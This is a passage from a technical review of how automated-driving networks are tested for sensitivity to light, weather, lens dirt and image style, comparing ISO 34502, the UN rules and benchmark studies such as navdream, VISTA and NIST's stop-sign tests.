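ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), uses the same division, with separate annexes on critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. It appeared two years after the first version of the Japanese framework. The perception annex is 21 pages long, compared with six for traffic and four for vehicle control. All three annexes are "informative", meaning they give guidance rather than requirements.

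The standard applies only to limited-access highways, where the difficult cases of city driving, such as children between parked cars, rarely occur. The Japanese manufacturers also began with these highways, but extended their traffic scenarios to ordinary roads in 2023 and added pedestrian scenarios in 2026.

Published schemes for scenario-based testing therefore include light and weather, and a tester who varies only speeds and gaps is using less than they provide. Vehicles on public roads have crashed in glare, fog and dust, so the schemes' coverage of sensors is well justified.

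### Clear signals that a network misreads

The principle models start with what can go wrong between the road and the sensor's output. They cover a *degraded signal*, in which the data have lost or distorted something the vehicle needs, as when the car and the road merge into one white patch. A network can also fail on a *misread clear signal*, in which the data contain everything needed to drive safely but the network responds wrongly because of what it learned. For a camera, one rough check is to show the same images to a careful driver. If she can see what to do and the network does the wrong thing, the fault is probably in the network.

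ISO's scenario-based analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. Random hardware faults in sensors and a machine-learning algorithm's limitations in classifying a detected object are "neglected". ISO reasonably argues that an analysis that hardly depends on how a particular system works can be applied to many systems, which makes it useful to regulators. If the analysis included the peculiarities of one network, it would have to be revised for the next.

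A separate, system-based analysis covers the excluded problems, and ISO refers to two other standards for it. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Engineers can turn the findings into further test scenarios. ISO mentions a case similar to a misread clear signal, in which an attacker puts stickers on traffic signs. Security analysts identify the attack, and testers then check whether the vehicle withstands it.

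The standards do assign responsibility for this problem, but a developer who follows only ISO 34502 has done only part of the work. The rest is harder for an end-to-end network. One of ISO's sample test objectives limits how often the perception element passes a wrongly perceived object to the control element. Engineers can count such errors in a modular vehicle, but in a network that steers from pixels they may be able to count only instances of bad driving. Another sample objective limits how often undesired behaviour occurs in a given scenario, and it can be applied to both modular vehicles and end-to-end networks.

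The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association defines its disturbances and pass criteria without mentioning machine learning. A network might learn to use a warning sign as a context cue and start a lane change at every such sign. The camera has recorded the sign correctly, so this is not a perception disturbance in the physical sense. No other road user has done anything, and the tyres have not lost grip. The network's decision is wrong, but the only disturbance the association's framework defines for decisions is traffic. Experimenters can test for this error by adding or removing the sign on an otherwise identical route.

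The association also limits its evaluation to events that are both foreseeable and preventable. It calls an event foreseeable if people could normally anticipate it from past cases, the context or expert knowledge. A learned habit that nobody suspects therefore stays outside the evaluation until an incident reveals it. The association expects manufacturers to collect such incidents and use them to improve their systems, so more events should become foreseeable over time. This approach is reasonable for rare surprises, but less so for learned habits that may change with each retraining.

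In practice the two kinds of failure overlap. A network trained only at midday may fail at sunset even if the camera handles the light perfectly. A test that varies the sun's height would still find the failure, although engineers who blamed overexposure would repair the wrong part. The test is less reliable if engineers run only the worst value, assuming that a vehicle that copes with the sun on the horizon will also cope with it at 15 degrees. That is plausible for overexposure, but a network confused by a bridge's shadow across the lane might fail only when the sun is high enough to cast one there.

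### What scenario languages cannot express

Machine perception researchers have also studied this gap. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021) discusses how to describe *corner cases*, rare or critical situations that training data contain rarely or never. Some corner cases come from the sensor (dead pixels), some from the content of the scene (an unfamiliar object) and some from the order of events. A separate group, the "method layer", contains cases in which a model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. This group is the closest match for the misread clear signal.

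Bogdoll and colleagues find existing scenario descriptions limited for describing corner cases. Many corner cases are by definition missing from a description of the operational design domain. Some engineers write the domain as a table of features and possible values. They can combine the entries in unusual ways, but the table cannot express a case that depends on what happened earlier. In one sequence of three images, a pedestrian is visible, disappears behind a vehicle and reappears. The middle image alone shows an ordinary junction without a pedestrian, but a correct description has to keep her in the scene and mark her as hidden.

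Some corner cases are easy to put into words. Bogdoll and colleagues describe one roadside scene as a pedestrian who is not moving, wears a costume and faces the camera. The six-layer model could represent all of these details. But a tester could not tell from the description that the case is difficult, because the difficulty depends on the network. A network trained on recordings from a carnival might have no trouble with it.

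They therefore propose describing the training data in the same language as the tests, so that developers can see which cases the network has met. This would help with the costume, but it would help with context cues only if developers also count combinations. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 training drives contain a warning sign, and the same 200 contain a lane change. Counting single items would show plenty of both, but developers would have to count pairs to see that the network has never met the sign without the lane change, and so had no way to learn that one can occur without the other. This is pairwise coverage applied to the training data, and it works only if somebody thought to record the signs.

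Software can also search for failures without such a list. Bogdoll and colleagues mention DeepXplore, which creates corner cases automatically but cannot describe them. An engineer who uses it may find a failure without knowing which feature of the image caused it.

### The UN rules on automated driving systems

Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping, while the new UN rules apply to automated driving systems in general, including driverless ones. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026. They were not yet in force in early December. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries concerned have six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It takes effect at the end of that period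 unless more than a fifth of them object.

A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries, such as the United States, that belong to a different vehicle agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country would still have to adopt the regulation into its national rules.

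From early on, the UN work aimed to cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations within the operational design domain, according to DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a methodological document from the French transport ministry. The approach that followed depends heavily on the manufacturer. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Global Technical Regulation also requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

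An authority can run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors should choose scenarios for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the choice depends on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. An assessor can therefore ask for low sun or fog if the vehicle is meant to drive in them. A learned habit is harder to catch this way, because it appears in neither the design domain nor the safety case unless the manufacturer already knows about it. Poddey and colleagues warned about tests that share the design's blind spots in this way.

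Monitoring after release avoids that weakness, but how much it reveals depends on what manufacturers must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance for the rules sets thresholds for "critical occurrences". A needless lane change on an empty road might fall below them, although the same behaviour could cause a crash in heavier traffic.

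## Tests that change the image and keep the road the same

A sweep over speeds and gaps cannot show whether a network reacts to *appearance*, which means how a scene looks to the sensor when the positions and shapes of things stay the same. Several research groups have tested for this by changing the image and leaving the traffic unchanged. Comparing recordings made in rain with recordings made in sunshine would not isolate the effect of appearance, because the rainy ones often come from other streets, where a network might do worse because the junctions are harder.

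### Ten styles for every scene

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, a benchmark called *navdream*. The benchmark starts with 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real city driving that leaves out trivial stretches such as waiting at a standstill. The image-generating model Flux redrew the pictures from three forward-facing cameras in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, sunrise, sunset, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a vintage photograph and toy-like graphics named after the CARLA simulator.

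Flux alters only the pictures, so the correct path stays the same. The scoring software uses the recorded positions of the road edges, vehicles and pedestrians, so a network's score can change only if it plans a different path. As long as the kerb in the snowy picture is where it was in the original, the network should steer the same way.

Each network receives the pictures, the car's own speed and recent motion, and a command such as "left", and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model drives that path without giving the network any further pictures, and the software checks the result against nine criteria. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, combine them into the *Extended Predictive Driver Model Score*, or EPDMS:

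EPDMS = (NC · DAC · DDC · TLC) × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The penalties in the first bracket check that the car causes no collision (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). Each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, though NC and DDC can also be ½. They are multiplied together, so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The second bracket is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC).

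For example, a plan that avoids every penalty, scores 0.8 for progress, fails on lane keeping and passes the rest gets (5 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16, or 81 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the same plan clips the pavement, it gets 0. The software ignores a violation that the human driver also committed in that scene, because briefly entering the opposite lane may be the right way to pass an obstacle.

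### How three networks reacted

Wang and colleagues tested three networks: LTF, which calculates one path directly; DiffusionDrive, which refines a set of rough paths step by step; and GTRS-Dense, which scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. The final results cover 60% of the scenes and five of the ten styles, because a comparison described below used the other five styles for training.

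| Average score, original → restyled | LTF | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 84.5 → 76.0 | 87.3 → 80.4 | 87.9 → 82.9 |
| No collision caused | 97.8 → 94.7 | 98.4 → 96.6 | 99.0 → 97.7 |
| Stays on drivable area | 92.4 → 87.5 | 94.4 → 90.0 | 98.1 → 96.4 |
| Lane keeping | 95.6 → 92.0 | 96.4 → 92.7 | 93.6 → 92.0 |
| Progress | 87.7 → 86.2 | 87.6 → 86.1 | 81.8 → 75.9 |
| Traffic lights | 99.6 → 99.5 | 99.7 → 99.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 |

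All three got worse, but in different ways. Most of LTF's drop in score came from the penalties. Its total score fell by 10%, but its rate of failing the drivable-area check rose by almost two thirds, from 7.6% of the original scenes to 12.5% of the restyled ones. For GTRS-Dense the same rate nearly doubled, from 1.9% to 3.6%, but roughly half of its drop in score came from slower and less comfortable plans. In one restyled scene, its planned path hardly moved the car.

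These three networks responded to appearance, so varying speeds and gaps without changing the images' appearance would have missed the extra failures.

### Freezing the image encoder

An end-to-end network usually begins with an *encoder*, which turns the image into a grid of numerical features. Training on driving data normally adjusts the encoder along with the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues replaced it with DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder trained on a vast number of unlabelled images, and froze it so that training adjusted only the later parts of the network. They also tried adding the other five styles to the training data.

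| EPDMS points lost on restyled images | LTF | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Five other styles added to training | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Frozen DINOv3 encoder | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the frozen encoder, the networks lost about 1% or less, although they had not been trained on any of the ten styles. Their scores on the original images stayed about the same or rose slightly. Adding styles to the training data helped less, probably because the networks learned to cope with those particular styles more than with changes of style in general.

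A further comparison separates the effect of freezing from the effect of DINOv3 itself. Wang and colleagues trained LTF twice with a smaller version of DINOv3, once frozen and once adjustable. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On the restyled ones, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the adjustable version 79.9, so training the encoder on driving data brought back most of the sensitivity. They think the encoder came to specialise in textures and other peculiarities of the driving data. It may also have lost some of its general knowledge, and the scores fit both explanations.

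On NAVSIM's standard test, the adjustable version scored slightly higher, 86.8 against 86.4, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the more fragile network.

*FROST-Drive* (2026) also reports better driving with a frozen encoder, on data from Waymo. The encoder came from a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, so its advantage over a smaller fine-tuned encoder may be due to that model as much as to the freezing. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trains driving networks on frozen features too, and tests them in closed loop.

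### Different networks, different lists

The factors that a test needs to include depend on the network. The original LTF and the version with the frozen DINOv3 encoder receive the same images and drive the same roads, but a tester would need to include appearance in the scenarios for the original and could almost leave it out for the DINOv3 version.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison, testing seven networks on NAVSIM with strong random noise added to the images. The networks were scored with PDMS, an earlier and simpler version of EPDMS. On clean images, all seven scored between 87.1 and 91.4. Noise lowered their scores by 1.0 to 13.5 points, and the network with the lowest clean score lost the least. A network's score on clean images therefore does little to predict how well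 it will cope with noise.

Even the order of importance can change. Fang and colleagues also applied several image filters to recordings from nuScenes, another driving dataset, and measured how often the planned path would have hit something.

| Planned collisions | Clean | Strong noise | Fog filter | Snow filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.95% | 0.32% | 0.97% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.36% | 0.53% |

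Noise more than tripled UniAD's collision rate, while fog hardly affected it. Fog harmed CoIRL-AD more than noise did, doubling its collision rate. A tester who had studied only UniAD might drop fog to save runs, and would then miss this effect.

This is a problem for any fixed catalogue that has to serve every vehicle, but a developer could keep the list short by testing the network on navdream's images after each retraining and turning only the factors it responds to into scenario parameters. Wang and colleagues needed about 960 GPU-hours to make the 69,120 images, which work for any network that takes the same camera views.

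### Thirty-two ways to spoil an image

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to degrade the image with simple filters. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 types of *perturbation* in the literature, such as noise, blur, fog, colour changes and black shapes drawn over the image. They kept 32, dropping five that could make the image invalid as a driving scene, for example by turning it upside down, and one that took too long to compute.

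They set the strength by eye, increasing each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. This is close to the careful-driver check, which helps distinguish misreading a clear signal from receiving a degraded one, although recognising what a still picture shows is easier than driving from it.

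Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving-assistance systems. SegFormer is a component that labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with 1 for a perfect match. DAVE-2 is a small end-to-end network that steers and controls the throttle. They trained and tested it separately in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They ran each perturbation on ten roads at five strengths, which makes 50 closed-loop runs. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

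| Perturbation | Closest real condition | SegFormer overlap | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary driving | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | electronic sensor noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Brightness | strong light | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Fog | fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | falling snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Frosted glass | frost on the lens | 0.62 | 70% | 94% |
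| Black splatter | dirt on the lens | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| False colour | none | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | none | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Almost every perturbation caused some failures, though zigzag lines were a clear exception. A perturbation's effect in the component test did not predict its effect in the driving test. The snow filter barely affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 leave the road in 35 of the 50 runs in Udacity, while noise harmed SegFormer much more than DAVE-2. Results also differed between the two simulators, perhaps because they model the car's movement differently and each had its own trained copy of DAVE-2. Small differences in the table mean little, since one run accounts for two percentage points.

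Some failures involved speed instead of steering. In Donkey Car, stronger colours caused 27 failures, all because the car ran out of time. A test that counted only collisions and lane departures would have recorded none of them.

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the perturbations do not occur naturally. Those that imitate extreme light or a partly covered camera are the most relevant to a vehicle on the road. The artificial ones are still useful for training. Fine-tuning DAVE-2 on perturbed images raised its success rate in simulated fog from 14% to 57%. Its success rate in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, so part of the gain may come from extra training on new roads.

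### Dirt on the lens as a parameter

Noise, blur and dirt can become ordinary scenario parameters because a tester can vary their amount. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) produces light, moderate and heavy dirt by changing the number and strength of random patches. It places patches in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid over the image and makes them stronger where the image is bright. The dataset also includes scratches on the lens.

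In *PriorEye*, Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) tested GTRS-Dense on a harder version of NAVSIM, using overlays photographed with a real camera. Its EPDMS was 44.9 with a clean lens, 42.3 with mild mud, 40.0 with fingerprints, 34.6 with frost and 21.0 with heavy mud. Mild mud did less harm than fingerprints, so a single scale from clean to dirty would not describe the results well.

Heavy mud mainly degrades the image, and retraining can't restore the lost information. Yeon and colleagues instead gave the network stored street-level photographs of the route ahead, which can show the layout of a junction but not a pedestrian hidden behind the mud. The loss under heavy mud fell from 53% to 32%, which suggests that some of the missing information was about the fixed surroundings.

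### Whether the road stays the same

The conclusions from navdream depend on Flux keeping the road the same. Image models can shift a kerb or remove a cyclist, and then the "correct" path would no longer match the picture. Wang and colleagues describe the change in geometry as negligible, but Lambertenghi and colleagues had excluded style transfer from their tests because the results contained exaggerated textures and unrealistic colours.

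Even rare editing errors matter, because a badly edited image is more likely than a good one to cause a failure. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports a human check of edited images used to test image classifiers. The judges found that 299 of 300 edited images still showed what they were supposed to show. Among the edited images that the classifier got wrong, only 82.7% did, so about one apparent failure in six was caused by the edit. For driving images, *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a survey in which people compared the shape of the road and the direction of the turn before and after editing.

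The best evidence in navdream's favour is that the networks with the frozen encoder lost less than one point on the same restyled pictures. If Flux had often moved kerbs or erased cars, these networks would have planned worse paths too. Errors in the pictures can therefore explain only a small part of the 8.5 points that the original LTF lost, and the rest came from LTF failing to extract information that was still in the image.

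The correct speed is less certain than the correct path. A careful driver slows down in heavy snow, but the progress score does not account for weather. Some of the progress GTRS-Dense lost might therefore reflect sensible caution, though barely moving is hardly a good response. Caution cannot explain why LTF and DiffusionDrive left the drivable area more often.

### Realism and frequency

The vintage-photograph style can show that a network depends on colour or texture, but vehicles never meet such images on the road, so the size of the effect does not measure the risk there. The rain, dust and sunset styles are closer to real conditions. The published averages combine five styles, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

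The averages also weight each style equally. If conditions this difficult made up 5% of driving, LTF's average score would fall only from 84.5 to about 84.1, and about 8% of its departures from the drivable area would happen in those conditions. The 5% is hypothetical, since neither navdream nor the perturbation study reports how often such conditions occur.

Some real conditions are also missing from the benchmarks. The harder version of NAVSIM includes artificial views, which Cao and colleagues made by reconstructing recorded scenes in three dimensions. They first removed scenes in which water droplets or lens flare had seriously affected the cameras. Such scenes are hard to reconstruct, so removing them was reasonable, but a network can do well on the artificial views without being tested on images taken through a wet lens.

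### What a four-second plan leaves out

navdream scores one plan from one moment, so, as in any open-loop test, an error can neither grow nor be corrected. A network that drifts slowly towards the kerb may pass because it would leave the road only in the sixth second.

Scores of this kind partly predict closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight networks on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. One cautious network, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly. All of these results come from ordinary images, so they cannot show how a drop in score caused by restyling the images would affect closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues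 found similar agreement for 83 planners, but these were privileged planners, which take no images as input.

Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test of five networks on ten Bench2Drive routes, using clean images and images with strong noise. SparseDriveV2 completed six routes successfully with clean images and one with noise, and the number of routes on which it collided rose from two to eight. SimLingo went from seven successful routes to four. Two weaker networks completed as many routes with noise as without, but each had more collisions. These large effects suggest that four-second scores can understate the harm, but none of the five networks was among the seven in the NAVSIM noise test, and with only ten routes, a single route changes a result by ten percentage points.

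Computing time is the main obstacle to running navdream in closed loop. Flux needed about 50 seconds of processor time per image, whereas Lambertenghi and colleagues limited their filters to 33 milliseconds so that they could keep up with the simulator. A simulator could pause for each image, but one minute of driving with three cameras at ten frames per second would take about 25 hours on a single processor.

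## Tests that treat light, weather and setting as parameters

A closed-loop test can include real light and weather by having the network drive through recordings made in different conditions, which avoids the need for an image generator that takes 50 seconds per picture. VISTA, an open-source simulator from MIT, works this way. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a repeating cycle in which the simulator moves the car according to the network's command, finds the recorded frame taken closest to the new position, projects that frame into three dimensions, and redraws it from that position. If the network steers half a metre to the left of the recorded line, the next image shows the road from half a metre further left.

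In VISTA, the sun, rain and buildings all come from the recording. A night test uses a drive recorded at night, so the darkness is real, but the tester cannot turn a street recorded at noon into the same street at midnight.

### Five axes and a count of changes

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, by Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf, uses VISTA to turn setting, light and weather into test parameters. Five labels describe each environment.

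| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Scene | rural, urban |
| Season | spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Weather | dry, rain, snow |
| Time | day, night |
| Other road users | cars, animals |

The labels make 96 combinations. Mallak and Maalouf measure how far a test environment is from the training environment by counting the labels that differ. They trained most of their networks on drives along dry rural roads on summer days, with cars as the other road users. A rural summer night differs from that environment by one label, and a rainy summer night in a city differs by three.

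The networks usually receive one camera image per step. A run lasts 200 steps at 30 images per second, or just under seven seconds, and succeeds if the car reaches the end without, for example, hitting something or leaving the road. The losses below are averages over several networks, each compared with its own result in its training environment.

| Single change | Average loss of success |
|---|---|
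| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to moderate rain | 7% |

The rain figure probably isn't comparable with the others. In the detailed results, rain occurs only in the city, so a network trained only in the countryside was never tested with rain as the only change. The 7% seems to come from one of the stronger networks, which had also trained in the city and succeeded in 93.1% of its runs there in the rain.

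Several networks used frozen, pretrained image encoders, the approach that removed most of the sensitivity to appearance on navdream. The encoders were DINO, an earlier version of the encoder used on navdream, and two that learned from images paired with text, CLIP and BLIP-2.

| Average success rate | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
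| Small vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The first two networks succeeded in every run in their training environment but lost 59 and 37 points after a single change. A sweep over speeds and gaps on a dry summer day would have missed almost all of this drop. The pretrained features help a great deal, but BLIP-2 needs about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. DINO needs about 40 milliseconds, slightly more than the 33 milliseconds between frames.

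### Effects that do not add up

With all three encoders, success is higher after three changes than after two. Mallak and Maalouf take this as a sign that the factors interact, but it also reflects which environments are in each group. For the BLIP-2 network, the three-change group has only three environments. One is a snowy winter day with animals, where the network succeeded in 98.7% of its runs. The two-change group includes a dry city day with animals, where it succeeded in 63.6%.

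Four environments that differ only in scene and time give a cleaner comparison.

| Success of the BLIP-2 network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

The network's success rate falls by 39.4 points from countryside to city by day, and by 7.9 points from day to night in the countryside. If the two effects added up, the network would succeed in 52.7% of its runs in the city at night. It succeeded in 84.8%, which is 32 points more. With 100 runs per environment, chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large. The averages over several networks show the same pattern, with a loss of 28.6% for both changes together and 31% for either one alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges visible again at night.

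If the four environments were equally common, scene would explain 63% of the variance in the BLIP-2 network's failure rate, time would explain 8%, and their interaction would explain the rest. In the invented example with low sun, the interaction explained about 1%.

A tester who changes one factor at a time measures three cells of such a table and has to guess the fourth, which the other three don't constrain. Here the guess would be too pessimistic, and the developer might spend months improving performance on city nights when the problem is dry city days. Guesses can also be too optimistic. A small transformer trained on snowy winter days succeeded in 98% of runs after one change but only 49% after two. Only one of the 16 environments in the detailed results differs from that training environment by a single change, which is from cars to animals. If these were the only environments available,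 the 98% means that switching to animals hardly affected the network's performance, and the single-change tests provided no information about how it performs in summer or darkness.

The largest reported interaction is less certain. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together produced an 81% loss, which Mallak and Maalouf consider much worse than the separate effects. But the 31% loss at night is an average over other networks, and none of the 16 environments is a spring night, so these results do not show how darkness alone affects a network trained in spring.

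Pairwise coverage would ensure at least one test in a city at night, but the only such test might also include snow and animals. To measure how setting and time of day interact, a tester needs to run the city and one other setting both by day and at night, with everything else held fixed.

### What changes along with the label

An "urban" street may have tighter bends, more parked cars and more junctions, all of which a logical scenario could describe with traffic parameters. It also has different textures, shadows and colours. The 31% loss combines the effects of both, so it does not measure how much a better list of traffic parameters would have captured. navdream separates the two effects by restyling the pictures while keeping the road fixed.

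The night recordings may come from different streets than the day recordings, so even a comparison of day and night may not isolate the effect of light. The BLIP-2 network did worst in the dry city by day, with 60.6%, and reached 80.7% in the city in the rain. Since rain rarely makes driving easier, these results give some reason to suspect that the recordings differ in more than weather. The dry recordings may contain harder bends, or the sharp shadows of a sunny street may confuse the network. Recordings of the same street in both kinds of weather would help show which explanation is right.

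The labels are also coarse. "Night" covers both a lit avenue and an unlit lane, and Mallak and Maalouf recommend finer, possibly continuous factors. Their networks are small, and most learned from 14 recorded drives or fewer, so a commercial network trained on far more driving may lose much less performance. More varied training helped in their tests. Adding recordings of rural night driving to the BLIP-2 network's training data raised its success rate in the dry city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, even though the new recordings contained neither cities nor daylight.

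### Graded glare on a real car

A test can vary the strength of an effect instead of only labelling it present or absent. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied the earlier simulator study's image-filter approach to a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. Their software altered the live camera images before they reached a steering network based on DAVE-2. The car drove at 20 km/h past parked vehicles on a street without lane markings. The researchers started each effect at level 5, the strongest, and reduced it after every failure until the car completed the route.

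| Effect | Mean squared steering error on recorded images | Strongest level completed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | 2 |

This network could pass or fail a test labelled "glare" depending on how much glare the tester used. The middle column comes from an open-loop test and predicts the road results poorly. Raindrops changed the steering on recorded images far more than blur did, yet the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops and oversteered with moderate blur. Each limit depends on very few runs, so it could easily shift by a level. Fog is missing because the software took almost 0.3 seconds to add it to an image, about nine times the interval between frames.

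### Fog, sun and a hidden stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST varied several graded conditions at once to test five object detectors, not complete driving networks. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a heavily camouflaged one, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

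The detectors passed if their average confidence in the sign reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stayed there. They calculated this distance from the speed *s* in km/h, the reaction time *r* in seconds and the friction *f* of the road:

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

With a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet asphalt. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry value, 25.55 metres, throughout, so their test covers the effect of rain on the image but not on the tyres. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain passes, although the car would need about 51 metres to stop on the wet road.

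Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect of the weather parameters. The effect of weather also depended on what stood in front of the sign. In the baseline scenario, with good weather and a clear view, the detectors detected the sign with high confidence well before the car reached its stopping distance. A parked ambulance covering part of the sign delayed confident detection considerably.

| Conditions, with the ambulance | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
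|---|---|
| Clear day | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain at night | about 12.5 m |
| Night with cloud, moderate rain and fog | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance alone reduced the distance by more than 12 metres, and adding heavy rain and darkness reduced it by about one metre more, so here too the effects are not additive. The weather probably had little room to reduce the distance further because the sign came into view so late.

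Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 10 miles per hour, the detectors' confidence was high from 28 metres, but it dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering. At 25 miles per hour, they did not detect the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance. A human drove both times, so the errors could not affect the car. The drives confirm that such lapses happen with real cameras, but they did not test the ranking of fog and sun.

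Vassilev and colleagues call the full grid the more fundamental limitation of their design because the number of runs grows so fast. They recommend random sampling or a search guided by the known trouble spots.

### Rules learned from failures

After the tests have run, an algorithm can also search the results for the conditions that matter. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. Kim and colleagues described traffic scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which the tester gives every feature a range, and rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The features included weather, time, and the models, colours and positions of the cars. They then ran a car detector on each image. Learning algorithms used 950 images per scenario, each marked as correct or incorrect,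 to extract short rules for when the detector failed. For each rule, Kim and colleagues generated 500 new images that obeyed it and counted the failures.

| Scenario | Failures before | Failures under the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sticking out from a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | closer than 8.84 m, one car model |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | closer than 11.3 m, after 7:30, most kinds of weather |
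| Three cars merging, with the rising sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, one car's direction, another's colour |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | three car models, three colour ranges |

Distance, a traffic parameter, explained a surprising amount on its own in the first scenario. Keeping only images with the other car more than about 11 metres away reduced the failure rate from 34.7% to 10.6%. The learned rule for failures also included the car model. In the third scenario, the algorithm picked out the early morning, when the sun was low in front of the camera.

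But Kim and colleagues report that the rules missed most failures on the test images, and in some cases all of them. The last rule in the table is an extreme case. With 14 car models and all colours equally likely, a scene meets its six conditions about once in 180,000 draws, so the rule covers roughly one failure in 30,000. A developer can use it to get more examples of a particular mistake, but it accounts for almost none of the overall failure rate.

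In the junction scenario, the game added pedestrians near the camera on its own, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues think this is why the rule worked poorly there. The game did not record the pedestrians, so no rule could include them.

### A separate error model for each condition

Light can also change during a drive, for example when a car enters a tunnel. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk of such sequences of conditions without testing each sequence. It measures the network's errors separately in each condition, then combines the results in order.

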